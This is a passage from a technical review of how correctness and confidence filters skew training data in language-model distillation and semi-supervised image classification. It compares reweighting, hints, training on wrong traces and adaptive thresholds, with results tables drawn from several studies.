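Survey statisticians face a similar problem when some groups answer a questionnaire less often than others. They use inverse-probability weighting, which counts each response in proportion to 1 divided by its chance of being in the sample. In filtered distillation, a kept trace on problem x would get the weight 1/A(x), the inverse of the filter's acceptance rate on that problem. By the selection formula, the weighted frequency of the problem is then

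q(x) / A(x) = p(x) / Z,

which is the original mix. For a perfect correctness filter the weight is 1/c. In the worked example, 360 easy traces at a weight of 1.11, 200 medium traces at 2 and 20 hard traces at 20 each add up to 400.

Uniform reaches nearly the same result through sampling. Collecting 40 correct answers takes about 44 attempts at a pass rate of 0.9 and 800 at 0.05. The extra attempts do the work of the weights, and they supply new traces where weighting would count the same few traces many times. The match is inexact because of the cap, which left Level 5 problems with an average of 37 correct answers instead of 40. (Semi-supervised image classifiers have a related repair, a lower confidence threshold for classes that the model finds hard.)

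Even when the pass rates are known, weighting adds noise and multiplies the checker's errors on hard problems. The 20 hard traces in the example carry a third of the total weight, and by a standard formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², the 580 weighted traces are equivalent to only about 156 equally weighted ones. With the earlier checker that accepts 2% of wrong outputs, restoring the original mix raises the wrong share of the data from about 2% to about 10%, because the hard traces, which contain most of the errors, count for much more. Sampling until a quota is full multiplies errors in the same way, since the teacher stops when the checker has accepted 40 answers, whether or not all of them are correct.

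Reweighting cannot restore a problem with no kept outputs. In practice the loss is larger, because developers have to estimate each problem's pass rate from the same few attempts. With four attempts, a problem solved once gets a weight of 4, even if its true pass rate is 0.05 and its weight should be 20. The 81 hard problems that the teacher never solved get no weight. Hard problems then make up about 9% of the weighted data instead of a third.

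Guo, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing*, tested this kind of weighting on models that reason about images. They sampled eight attempts per problem and repeated the correct ones until each solved problem had eight copies. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this raised average accuracy on three tests from 40.98% to 42.78%. Accuracy was 42.47% when they instead made extra attempts at problems with more failures, 42.33% when they restarted the model partway through its successful solutions, and 41.78% when they capped each problem at four correct traces. Plain copies did as well as new solutions, which suggests that the balance between problems mattered more here than the variety of solutions. All the gains were under 2 points.

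*AdaSTaR* (Koh, Oh and colleagues, 2025) rebalances the problems during training, favouring those the model has trained on less and adjusting the difficulty as the model improves. It had the best accuracy on all six benchmarks tested and cut training computation by an average of 58.6%.

### What happens over repeated rounds

Tail narrowing may also hold back accuracy over several rounds of self-improvement. In the first round, Ding and colleagues fine-tuned four base models (7 or 8 billion parameters) on human-written solutions. In each later round, the model attempted every problem k times, and they retrained the base model on the correct attempts. Most of the improvement came early, and it stopped after about the third round. With k at 1 or 2, three of the four models ended up worse than after fine-tuning on the human-written solutions alone. The models solved so few hard problems that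 they were retrained mainly on problems they could already solve.

A plateau has many possible causes, so Ding and colleagues put the missing problems back. Whenever a model failed all k attempts at a problem, they added the reference solution to its training data. This raised accuracy at every setting they tried and was most useful at small k, where it reduced the decline. It is the study's best evidence that losing these problems held the models back. But humans wrote the reference solutions, and the ordinary rounds had dropped all human-written solutions, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of restoring the problems from the benefit of better solutions.

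Later studies found the same pattern in other settings. Guo and colleagues ran five rounds with their image-reasoning models. In the first round, the 16-attempt model scored 3.89 points higher than the 4-attempt model, but by the fifth round it was 0.39 points behind. The solutions also deteriorated. Those for the hardest problems shrank by 56.5% over the five rounds, to an average of 136 tokens, and became the shortest of any difficulty level.

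*Better, Faster* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested the rounds with three models on medical exam questions and GSM8K. With ten attempts per question, average accuracy rose by 4.7 points in the first round, 1.9 in the second and 0.7 in the third. With a single attempt, it rose by 1.9 and 0.8, then fell by 0.2. Even the 7-billion-parameter model failed all ten attempts on more than 500 of about 8,300 medical questions.

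### Guided Self-Improvement

More sampling helps with such problems, but at a growing price, so Ding and colleagues gave the model hints. Their method, Guided Self-Improvement, first samples eight attempts per problem as usual. It then retries every problem on which fewer than half the attempts were correct, up to eight more times, with one of four kinds of help:

- **The answer.** The model sees the correct final answer and writes the reasoning that leads to it.
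- **The full solution.** The model sees the reference solution and writes its own version.
- **Feedback.** A stronger model, Llama3-70B, comments on the failed attempt, and the smaller model tries again.
- **A head start.** The model gets the first steps of the reference solution, with more steps after each failure, and completes the rest.

They compared these hints with brute force, which retries the same problems up to 64 or 128 times without help. The table shows Llama3-8B's average accuracy on the three datasets used in training and on three others.

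| Method | Attempts | Coverage | Accuracy, training datasets | Accuracy, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | none | n/a | 37.3% | 38.7% |
| Self-improvement, 8 attempts | 0.24 million | 68.6% | 36.9% | 39.1% |
| Brute force, up to 64 | 0.85 million | 86.4% | 38.2% | 38.3% |
| Brute force, up to 128 | 1.26 million | 88.7% | 37.6% | 39.3% |
| Answer | 0.31 million | 98.5% | 38.7% | 40.2% |
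| Full solution | 0.29 million | 99.8% | 39.1% | 41.1% |
| Feedback | 0.31 million | 97.3% | 39.3% | 41.1% |
| Head start | 0.32 million | 90.2% | 41.6% | 41.3% |

Hints solved more problems than brute force with about a third or a quarter of the attempts, but solving more problems did not always lead to higher accuracy. The head start solved the fewest problems of the four hints and gave the highest accuracy on the training datasets, both here and for two of the other three models. Showing the answer solved over 98% of problems for every model. For three of the four, it covered many more problems than the better brute-force run but was slightly less accurate on the training datasets.

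The scores are also noisy. On MATH alone, Llama3-8B scored 14.4% with up to 64 brute-force attempts and 9.7% with up to 128, so gaps of a point or two between methods are weak evidence that one is better. The advantage of the head start is more credible because it appears for several models and is often larger than a point or two.

Coverage likely predicted so little in part because some hinted solutions are worse training data. Ding and colleagues found that a model shown the full solution skipped steps more often. They call this hint short-cutting, and a correctness filter does not catch it.

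### The bias that a visible answer brings

Given a hint h, the teacher samples traces from T(y | x, h) instead of T(y | x). Developers train the student on the kept traces, then test it without the hint. Hinting therefore repairs the mix of problems, q(x), but changes the distribution of solutions to each problem, q(y | x).

*One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) tests how strongly a visible answer influences a model by replacing the correct answer in the teacher's prompt with a wrong one chosen at random. The teacher ended on that wrong answer 59.1% of the time, about 46 points above chance. A teacher that derived its answers from the question would mostly have ignored the planted one.

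Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, tested how training on traces written with the answer in view affects the student. They had Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, solve 935 mathematics problems twice, once normally and once after seeing the answer and being asked to reason toward it. They kept only correct traces in both cases and trained one copy of the model on each set. On 500 MATH test problems, the copy trained on normal traces scored 95.1%, almost the same as the model before this training, while the copy trained on answer-shown traces scored 78.9%. The gap was zero on Level 1 problems, about 20 points on Levels 4 and 5, and 27 points on problems from the AIME competition, so the harm was greatest on the kind of problem that hints are meant to help with.

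The model that had seen the answer tended to write it down early and then justify it. The answer appeared in the first fifth of the reasoning in 47% of the answer-shown traces, compared with 27% of the normal ones. Lee and colleagues split the answer-shown traces by how early the answer appeared, and the early-answer half caused most of the drop in the student's performance. When they deleted the single line that first stated the answer, about 1.4% of a typical trace, the student recovered 83% of the lost performance.

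The instruction mattered more than whether the model saw the answer. When the prompt showed the answer but told the model to derive the result first, the loss fell from 16.2 points to 4.3, and with more neutral instructions it was about 1 point. Telling the model to hide the answer is less reliable. In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much seeing the answer reduces the model's uncertainty about each next token. Telling the model to keep the answer secret removed the answer's words from the text but made the model's choices depend more on the answer. They got better traces by having the model first write an outline of abstract steps, such as "calculate the ratio", and then fill it in. Students trained on a refined version of this method scored up to 10 points higher than students trained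 on the secrecy prompts.

Lee and colleagues' main experiment is harsher than the usual practice, because the model could also solve all 935 problems without help. Developers normally show the model the answer only when ordinary attempts have failed and they would otherwise have no trace. Lee and colleagues tested that case too, and the student still scored 4.0 points lower with the rescued traces than without them.

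In Ding and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, answer hints improved on plain self-improvement for all four models. The student's strength probably explains much of the difference. Ding and colleagues' models solved between a fifth and a half of the test problems, so even a flawed solution could teach them something, whereas Qwen3-8B started at 95% and had little to learn from one beyond bad habits. This explanation fits another of Lee and colleagues' models, which started at 79.6% and rose to 82.4% with answer-shown traces and 89.7% with normal ones. Zhong and colleagues found no benefit for a small model, which scored 41.6% on medical questions with or without answer hints.

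### Limiting what the hint can change

Recent methods are designed to keep the extra coverage without letting the answer shape the whole solution. Aichberger, Goliński and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems*, split a failed attempt into steps and pick those where the model was least certain, favouring early ones. Given the reference answer, the model proposes a different version of one of these steps, then continues from there without the answer, under its normal prompt. On 6,200 problems that Llama-3.1-8B had failed at first, this solved 48%, compared with 35% for the same number of fresh attempts. In a smaller test, the full method recovered 170 problems, compared with 148 for ordinary resampling of a step. When the researchers withheld the answer, the method still recovered 155 to 158.

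They then trained the model on each kind of data from 16,000 problems. All the datasets include the solutions the model got right the first time and differ only in what they add for the problems it failed. A test problem counts as solved if any of 33 attempts is correct.

| Added for the failed problems | MATH, 500 problems | AIME 2022–23 | AIME 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.7% | 19.6% | 23.5% |
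| Eight ordinary attempts | 87.1% | 21.7% | 23.1% |
| One attempt with the answer shown | 88.1% | 20.0% | 26.5% |
| Eight attempts with the answer shown | 84.2% | 14.1% | 19.1% |
| Branching from a failed attempt | 88.0% | 24.3% | 28.1% |

When trained on eight full attempts per failed problem, all generated with the answer in view, the student did worse than when those problems were left out, in line with Lee and colleagues' result. Using one such attempt per problem did no harm, perhaps because it added far fewer of these traces. Ordinary resampling brought back many hard problems but made almost no difference to accuracy. Branching did best on the AIME tests, but the ranges around these scores overlap, and Aichberger and colleagues trained each model once and picked the best checkpoint using the test sets.

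Other researchers keep the hinted traces and change how the student learns from them. *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (2026) uses a training loss that lowers the probability of tokens typical of a model taking shortcuts toward a known answer. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) applies hints during reinforcement learning and accepts a hinted solution only if it is correct and better than the model's unaided attempts. In a simulation with artificial problems, training without hints reached 99.1% on easy problems and stayed at 0% on hard ones, while the guided version reached 99.5% on the hard ones and accepted an average of 7.4 hinted solutions per run. So few were enough because the same difficult decisions recurred across the simulated problems, which may be only partly true of real ones.

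Zhong and colleagues look for the correct answer inside failed attempts rather than using hints. A reasoning model sometimes reaches the right result midway and then abandons it. Their method finds that point by matching the text against the reference answer, cuts the trace there and asks the model to answer immediately. With this repair alone, their smallest model scored 44.5% on the medical questions, up from 41.6% with ordinary sampling. Text matching could select a passage that reaches the right option by luck, which is more likely on a multiple-choice exam than in mathematics. The method skips a question if none of the failed attempts reaches the answer.

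## The case for training on wrong outputs as well

Extra sampling, hints and repaired attempts all rest on the assumption that a student needs to see correct traces. Some researchers question this, pointing out that a trace can run to a thousand tokens or more, and that one mistake can make the final answer wrong even when most of the steps are correct.

*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang et al., 2026) shows two traces for the product 8/4 × 12/8 × 16/12 × … × 2008/2004, in which each numerator cancels the next denominator, leaving 502. Both traces simplify the fractions, recognise the cancellation and carry it through, but one starts counting at 2 instead of 1 and arrives at 503/2. A correctness filter discards that trace, although a student could learn the cancelling method from either one. Keeping such traces would also remove the skew toward easy problems without extra sampling,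 because without a filter every problem contributes all of its traces.

### Filters compared with random selection

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *Open Thoughts*, tested answer filters while building a public dataset for reasoning models. For each of mathematics, programming and science, they generated 63,200 answers with DeepSeek-R1, 16 per question. For each filter, they drew 31,600 of the answers that passed, fine-tuned the same student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on them, and averaged its scores on eight tests covering all three subjects. For comparison, they trained the student on 31,600 answers picked at random and on all 63,200.

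| Answers used for training | Number | Mathematics data | Programming data | Science data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63,200 | 41.9 | 42.2 | 38.3 |
| Random half | 31,600 | 41.6 | 39.8 | 36.5 |
| Agree with the majority | 31,600 | 41.0 | 41.3 | 35.7 |
| Judged correct by GPT-4o-mini | 31,600 | 40.0 | 40.7 | 35.6 |
| Shortest | 31,600 | 41.1 | 42.0 | 36.2 |
| Longest | 31,600 | 40.5 | 41.0 | 37.5 |

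Each score has a standard error of 0.3 to 0.5 points, so a gap of about a point between two rows could be due to chance. With training sets of equal size, filtering by GPT-4o-mini's verdicts did worse than random selection on mathematics (by 1.6 points) and science (by 0.9) but better on programming (by 0.9). The majority filter gained 1.5 points on programming and lost a little on the other two subjects. Averaged over the three subjects, the majority filter gained nothing and the GPT-4o-mini filter lost about half a point.

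No filter clearly beat training on everything. The best filter for programming, with a score of 42.3, was a small text classifier that Guha and colleagues had trained to prefer DeepSeek-R1's style of answering to GPT-4o-mini's, and it did not check the code. They dropped answer filtering and published 1.2 million unfiltered examples. A 7-billion-parameter student trained on these scored 53% on AIME 2025 and was then the best model of its size with public training data.

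The experiment is weaker evidence about correctness filters that use an answer key, because neither the GPT-4o-mini filter nor the majority filter had one. GPT-4o-mini is a weaker reasoner than DeepSeek-R1 and was prompted only to judge whether an answer was correct. It may have rejected sound answers to the hardest questions because it could not follow them. Choosing the questions had a much larger effect than filtering the answers. When Guha and colleagues kept the mathematics questions to which another language model wrote the longest responses, the average was 41.9, compared with 35.2 for randomly chosen questions.

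*In Good GRACEs* did use an answer key, and its result also favours leaving the data unfiltered. The students were 1-billion-parameter Llama models trained on GSM8K answers from 15 teachers, each sampled at four levels of randomness. Unfiltered students got all 16 answers per question. For the filtered students, the researchers removed the wrong answers and refilled the 16 places by sampling the correct ones with replacement. If a teacher had solved a question 4 times in 16, each correct answer appeared about four times. Questions with no correct answer were dropped. The filtered students did worse, but they also had fewer distinct texts and fewer questions, so the result does not prove that the wrong answers themselves were useful.

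### Students that never saw a correct trace

Yu, Liang and colleagues had Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, write 16 traces for each of 3,000 mathematics problems. Of the 48,000 traces, 22,222 reached the reference answer and 25,778 did not. They trained one copy of each student on the correct traces and another on the incorrect ones. They did this with the standard loss and again with a variant that sums the token probabilities instead of their logarithms. The table gives average accuracy in percent over five mathematics tests.

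| Student | Untuned | Standard loss, correct | Standard loss, incorrect | Variant, correct | Variant, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 6.9 | 26.5 | 25.9 | 30.7 | 30.5 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 19.1 | 42.8 | 43.2 | 44.1 | 42.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 20.1 | 39.2 | 38.0 | 39.6 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 17.5 | 29.2 | 26.7 | 29.6 | 29.0 |

They calculated that the students trained on incorrect traces reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct traces, and 94.7% of their improvement over the untuned models. The students trained on correct traces still scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons, and their average lead across all eight was 0.9 points. Correctness therefore seems to help here, but very little compared with the 10 to 25 points that each student gained from training.

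The pattern held in most of the study's other checks. On tests of general knowledge, graduate-level science and programming, students trained on correct traces and students trained on incorrect ones differed by about a point on average, and sometimes the incorrect traces gave the better score. With a different teacher, Gemma3-12B, the 4-billion-parameter student scored 38.5% after training on correct traces and 38.4% after training on incorrect ones. When Qwen3-4B wrote much longer traces in its "thinking" mode, the same student scored 46.5% with correct traces and 44.4% with incorrect ones. That is one of the larger gaps in the study, and it may mean that errors do more harm in long traces, but the gap for the 1.7-billion-parameter student was only half a point on the same data.

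The benefit of adding wrong traces shrank as the number of correct traces grew. The smallest student scored 20.4% after training on 512 correct traces and 26.4% when Yu, Liang and colleagues added 2,560 wrong ones. The larger set has six times as many traces, so some of the gain probably comes from quantity alone. Still, wrong traces could help a developer whose teacher usually fails, since that developer has few correct traces and many wrong ones already generated.

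Two further experiments varied the problems instead of the answers. In one, the teacher made about 64,000 attempts in every condition, spread over anything from 500 problems with 128 attempts each to 16,000 problems with 4 each, and the researchers kept only the correct attempts. The 4-billion-parameter student scored 43.8% at both extremes. For the other three students, the extremes differed by 1.2 points or less, and the larger of these differences favoured the 500 problems.

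In the other experiment, they trained students only on problems the students could already solve reliably. They kept a problem if the untuned student solved it in at least seven of eight attempts, which left 444 problems for an 8-billion-parameter model and 643 for a 14-billion-parameter one. The teacher then wrote enough traces for these problems to match the size of the main dataset. Both students improved about as much as students trained on 3,000 random problems, though there were few new answers for them to learn.

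### Wrong traces come from harder problems

The comparison between correct and incorrect traces changes two things at once. A correct set weights each problem by its pass rate c(x), while an incorrect set weights it by its fail rate, 1 − c(x). In the worked example from the first section, with 100 problems at each level and four attempts at each, the split looks like this:

| Problems | Pass rate | Correct traces | Share of correct set | Wrong traces | Share of wrong set |
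|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9 | 360 | 62% | 40 | 6% |
| Medium | 0.5 | 200 | 34% | 200 | 32% |
| Hard | 0.05 | 20 | 3% | 380 | 61% |

The wrong set has the same mix of problems as *DART-Math*'s Prop2Diff data, which helped small general-purpose students on MATH when the traces were correct. A student trained on wrong traces therefore gets harder problems but worse solutions. Any benefit from the harder problems could offset any harm from the wrong steps, and a near tie would then hide that harm.

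Matching the sets by problem would separate the effect of correctness from that of problem difficulty. For each problem that the teacher sometimes solves and sometimes fails, a researcher would put some correct traces in one set and the same number of incorrect traces in the other. Sixteen traces per problem are enough to do this for many problems, though most of the matched problems would be of medium difficulty, because the teacher rarely produces both kinds of trace for very easy or very hard ones. Yu, Liang and colleagues compared the correct and incorrect traces without matching them.

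Their experiment with mastered problems suggests that the harder mix concealed little harm. Students trained on easy problems alone did as well as students trained on a random mix, so difficulty seems to have mattered little in that setting. However, the *DART-Math* results suggest that difficulty does matter for some students of similar size, and the mastered-problems experiment used a different pair of students from the main comparison.

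The labels may also be unreliable. The checker compared final answers with a key, and such checkers reject some correct answers, as Hugging Face's did. If 2% of the 25,778 "incorrect" traces were correct, the set would contain over 500 correct traces. Training on 512 correct traces raised the smallest student from 6.9% to 20.4%. Mislabelled traces probably don't explain the whole result, because they would make up so little of the training, but they make it less certain that a student improved without seeing any correct work.

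### Weak teachers

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tried much poorer teachers in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*. They trained large students on traces from smaller models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. Each teacher wrote one trace per problem for MATH Levels 3 to 5. The table gives percentage scores on 500 MATH test problems.

| Teacher and student (billions of parameters) | Teacher | Untuned student | All traces | Correct only | Incorrect only |
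|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 7 | 32.2 | 60.2 | 52.0 | 69.2 | n/a |
| 1.5 and 7 | 59.0 | 60.2 | 71.2 | 79.0 | 70.2 |
| 7 and 14 | 77.8 | 62.2 | 78.8 | 80.8 | 78.2 |
| 14 and 32 | 80.6 | 60.4 | 83.6 | 83.8 | 83.2 |

Training on incorrect traces alone raised every student that tried it by 10 to 23 points, consistent with the findings of Yu, Liang and colleagues. But training on correct traces gave the best result in every row. The advantage of filtering over training on all traces shrank as the teacher got stronger, from 17.2 points for the weakest teacher to 7.8, 2.0 and then 0.2 for the strongest.

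Training on the weakest teacher's unfiltered traces lowered the student's score from 60.2% to 52.0% on MATH and from 25.6% to 16.3% on OlympiadBench. Training on the filtered traces raised both scores. This teacher gets two thirds of MATH test problems wrong, and its errors are presumably worse than one miscounted index. Yu, Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their own incorrect traces came from a competent teacher and include many near misses, so their conclusion applies best to small local errors.

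The averages over all five of Yuan, Xiao and colleagues' tests also favour filtering. The 14-billion-parameter student averaged 50.0% when trained on all traces, 53.2% on correct ones and 50.3% on incorrect ones. One of the tests, the AMC 2023 mathematics contest, has only 40 problems, so each is worth 2.5 points on that test. In the last three rows, the students trained on correct traces solved 8, 3 and 6 more of these problems than those trained on incorrect traces. Without the AMC, the gaps in the averages shrink from 7.0, 2.9 and 3.9 points to 3.7, 1.8 and 1.1.

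These comparisons mix correctness with difficulty even more thoroughly, since each problem has only one trace and the correct and incorrect sets therefore share no problems. The sets probably also differ in size. If the strongest teacher solved about 80% of the training problems, as it did on the test, it produced four correct traces for every incorrect one. In that case, the 32-billion-parameter student trained on the incorrect traces did nearly as well on MATH with a quarter of the data, which suggests that a good teacher's incorrect traces are useful for training.

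### What the students may be learning

To explain their results, Yu, Liang and colleagues propose the Behavioral Hypothesis, which holds that a student in distillation mainly learns how to organise a long solution: how to split a problem into parts, work through the steps in order and keep going. The student applies these habits to mathematics it already knows from earlier training. If that is right, it learns them from a trace whether or not the final answer is correct, and one wrong number matters little.

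They tested this by giving each student the problems it had trained on. A student that had memorised incorrect traces would repeat the wrong answers. Instead, the 4-billion-parameter student trained on incorrect traces solved 34.6% of these problems, 21.5 percentage points more than before training, and the one trained on correct traces solved 36.4%. However, a teacher's wrong answers to a problem often differ from one another, so there may have been no single wrong answer to memorise. Students might learn a mistake more readily if the teacher makes it every time.

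The detailed scores in the same study also support the hypothesis. Before training, the four students got about 16% of their attempts right on average, but they solved 55% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts. After training on correct traces with the standard loss, these figures were 34% and 64%, and after training on incorrect traces, 33% and 63%. Training more than doubled the share of successful attempts but increased the share of problems solved at least once much less, as one would expect if the students mostly became more reliable on problems they could already sometimes solve.

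The style of the traces mattered a great deal. Yu, Liang and colleagues trained students on short, medium and long solutions, which averaged 426, 1,337 and 9,062 tokens. With the standard loss, the 4-billion-parameter student scored 22.8%, 42.8% and 45.6%. The short solutions came from a different dataset, and students trained on them for one pass instead of the usual three, so length is not the only difference. Still, the 20-point gap between short and medium is far larger than any gap they found between correct and incorrect traces.

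Yuan, Xiao and colleagues found a similar effect when they compared a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher trained to reason step by step with a 32-billion-parameter teacher that wasn't. The larger teacher scored higher on the AMC, with 42.5% compared with 27.5%. But the 7-billion-parameter student scored 71.2% on MATH after learning from the small teacher and 67.2% after learning from the large one. *In Good GRACEs* reports that Google's Gemma models, which solve GSM8K problems well, made poor teachers for small students on that dataset. Their answers were about 140 to 170 tokens long, compared with 210 to 330 for most other teachers.

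### Where the hypothesis should fail

If students mainly learn how to organise knowledge they already have, wrong traces should do more harm when the student lacks that knowledge, most obviously on questions of fact. A student can redo a faulty calculation it has seen, but it can't work out a fact it never learned.

*In Good GRACEs* has some evidence that a teacher's correctness matters more when the answer is a fact. Its tests include ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, such as what most likely caused a fold in layers of sedimentary rock (the convergence of crustal plates). Across the 15 teachers, the rank correlation between the teacher's accuracy and the student's accuracy after training was 0.82 on ARC, but only 0.11 on GSM8K. However, more accurate teachers may also write better explanations, so this comparison between teachers does not show the effect of filtering a single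 teacher's answers.

Yu, Liang and colleagues found no such harm when they trained students on science questions. Their 4-billion-parameter student scored 34.8% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, after training on correct traces and 36.4% after training on incorrect ones. But a wrong fact in training would mostly damage answers about that fact, and a separate test set covers other facts. A better experiment would train a student on wrong answers to factual questions and then retest it on the same questions. The experiment that retested students on their training problems did this for mathematics, where a student can recompute the answer.

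Short answers should be another exception, since a one-word label has no structure to imitate. In a long trace, a slip may affect a few dozen tokens out of a thousand, and the student also learns from the rest. When a one-word label is wrong, the whole output is wrong. Feng and colleagues' theorem covers this case, in which a majority of wrong labels ruins the student. All of Yu, Liang and colleagues' main experiments used traces averaging over a thousand tokens, so they didn't test classifiers or students that learn to answer without reasoning.

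The hypothesis also suggests that wrong traces should hurt small students' performance most, because small students know less to begin with. The evidence so far doesn't support this. The 1.7-billion-parameter student lost only 0.6 and 0.2 points with the two loss functions, while the largest drop, 2.5 points, was for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. The 1-billion-parameter student in *In Good GRACEs* did better without a filter. However, these students were learning a kind of mathematics common in their pretraining data, so a small student might behave differently in an unfamiliar subject.

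### Using the mistakes

So far the student has treated wrong traces as examples to copy. Xu and colleagues use them as examples to avoid, in a method they call Reinforcement Distillation, or REDI. The student first trains on correct traces in the ordinary way. Then it trains on pairs, each with a correct trace y⁺ and a wrong trace y⁻ for the same problem x, and the training adjusts it to reduce

−(1/|y⁺|) log P(y⁺ | x) + α (1/|y⁻|) log P(y⁻ | x),

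where |y| is the number of tokens in a trace and α is a weight below 1. The first term makes the correct trace more likely and the second makes the wrong one less likely.

The second term is risky. For a token with probability p, the training signal from log p grows in proportion to 1/p, so the term pushes harder against a token as it becomes less likely, and it has no minimum. Too much of it can severely damage a model's ability to write. Giving the term a weight below 1 limits this damage. Pairing the traces also helps, because one term pushes up the steps they share while the other pushes them down, leaving most of the pressure on the steps that differ.

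Xu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student on 131,000 examples in this way, and it scored 83.1% on the 500 MATH test problems. Cheng and colleagues had less success suppressing failed traces, perhaps because they had only one attempt per task, and so had no successful trace of the same task to keep a failed trace's sound steps from being suppressed too. REDI's pairs also control for difficulty, since both traces come from the same problem. But each pair requires a correct trace, so the method cannot use problems that the teacher never solves.

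A teacher can also turn a wrong solution into a correct one by going back over it. In *Stepwise-Querying*, Yu, Wang and Wang (2026) start with a brief solution and then ask the teacher about each step separately. They describe the first answer as provisional in the prompt and instruct the teacher to derive the step from the problem, check its conditions and correct any error. For the equation √((x − 1)²) = 2, a teacher that only explains the answer x = 3 can miss the other solution, x = −1, while one that works through all the cases should find it. Because the method filters solutions only after this second pass, a wrong first answer can still yield a training example. Across two teachers, two students and four tests of mathematics and programming, it had the best score in 14 of 16 comparisons with three other methods.

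The same study measured how much individual steps help. A student reads an explanation of one step and tries to complete that step, and the measure compares its success rate with two kinds of explanation. On GSM8K, traces with wrong final answers could still be useful when their intermediate steps were valid. This is indirect evidence about distillation, because the student is not trained on the explanations. It suggests that the validity of the steps is a better test of a trace than its final answer, but checking steps takes more than an answer key.

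## Whether confidence thresholds favour easy examples: evidence from image classifiers

Developers without an answer key can still filter by the model's own confidence. Researchers have studied this filter longest in image classification, where each image belongs to one of a fixed set of classes and the benchmark datasets come with true labels. A researcher can hide those labels during training, then use them to examine which images the filter kept or rejected.

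### Pseudo-labels and confirmation bias

In the usual setup, a developer has a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. A classifier trains on the labelled images, assigns pseudo-labels to the rest, and then trains on those too. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, describe the main danger as confirmation bias, in which the classifier learns its own mistakes, becomes more confident in them and then becomes harder to correct.

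With 4,000 labelled images, simple pseudo-labelling had error rates of 11.40% on CIFAR-10 and 48.54% on CIFAR-100, which are standard sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. Training on blends of two images and their labels, which discourages extreme confidence, lowered the errors to 7.16% and 41.80%. With only 500 labels on CIFAR-10, blending alone left the error at 32.10%, so the researchers also put a minimum number of labelled images in every training batch.

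A confidence threshold tackles the same problem by keeping doubtful pseudo-labels out. The best-known version comes from Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*. The classifier first looks at a slightly altered copy of each unlabelled image u, for example a mirrored one, and gives each class a probability. If the highest probability q(u) reaches a threshold t, the most likely class becomes the pseudo-label ŷ(u), and the classifier trains to predict it from a heavily distorted copy. For a batch of N unlabelled images, the training reduces

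−(1/N) Σ 1[q(u) ≥ t] log P(ŷ(u) | distorted u),

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. An image below the threshold adds nothing to the sum, just as a discarded trace adds nothing to the distillation loss.

Sohn and colleagues set the confidence threshold to 0.95 and reached 94.93% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 250 labels. Raising the threshold to 0.97 or 0.99 did little harm, while a low threshold reduced accuracy by more than 1.5 points. A higher threshold keeps fewer pseudo-labels, but a larger share of them are correct, so Sohn and colleagues concluded that quality matters more than quantity. This is good evidence for a strict filter, but it comes from a single set of 250 labels on a dataset whose ten classes are equally common. The overall error rate also does not show which classes the filter underrepresented.

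### Why a single threshold starves hard classes

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *FreeMatch*, analyse a classifier that separates two equally common classes using one measurement, x. The values in each class follow a bell curve. The classifier's confidence in the upper class is

1 / (1 + exp(−β(x − m))),

where m is the midpoint between the centres of the two classes and β sets how quickly confidence rises with distance from it. The filter accepts an image only if x lies farther from the midpoint than

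(1/β) log(t / (1 − t)),

which is 2.94/β for a threshold of 0.95. They prove that the filter rejects more images as the two centres move closer together.

The effect is large even if the confidence is perfectly calibrated. Suppose both classes have a standard deviation of 1, in which case calibration requires β to equal the distance between the centres. The theorem then gives these figures for a threshold of 0.95:

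| Distance between centres | Accuracy on all images | Share of images accepted | Accuracy on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98% | 90% | 99.7% |
| 2 | 84% | 33% | 98% |
| 1 | 69% | 0.8% | 96% |

The accepted pseudo-labels are at least 96% accurate in every row, but the share of images accepted falls from 90% to under 1%. A developer who checks only the accuracy of the accepted labels would see almost no difference between the easy pair of classes and the hardest one.

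The spread of each class matters too. If the centres are 2 apart, β is 2, and the classes have standard deviations of 1 and 0.5, the filter labels 15.9% of all images as the wider class and only 9.0% as the narrower one. The two classes are equally common, so the filter creates the imbalance. Wang and colleagues point out that a higher threshold increases the imbalance.

### Thresholds that adapt to each class

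Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *FlexMatch*, observed this starvation during training. On CIFAR-10, FixMatch had reached only 56.35% accuracy after 200,000 training steps, and it was still doing poorly on half of the classes. FlexMatch gives each class its own threshold. If n(c) is the number of unlabelled images that the classifier assigns to class c with confidence above t, the threshold for that class is

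t(c) = t · M(n(c) / n_max), with M(z) = z / (2 − z),

where n_max is the count for the leading class. The leading class keeps the full threshold of 0.95. A class with half as many confident predictions gets a threshold of 0.32, so far more of its images enter the training data. With this change, accuracy after 200,000 steps was 94.29%.

The final error rates are less uniform:

| Dataset and number of labels | FixMatch | FlexMatch |
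|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 400 | 46.42% | 39.94% |
| STL-10 (photographs in ten classes), 40 | 35.97% | 29.15% |
| CIFAR-10, 40 | 7.47% | 4.97% |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | 4.21% | 4.19% |
| SVHN (digits from house numbers), 40 | 3.81% | 8.19% |
| SVHN, 1,000 | 1.96% | 6.72% |

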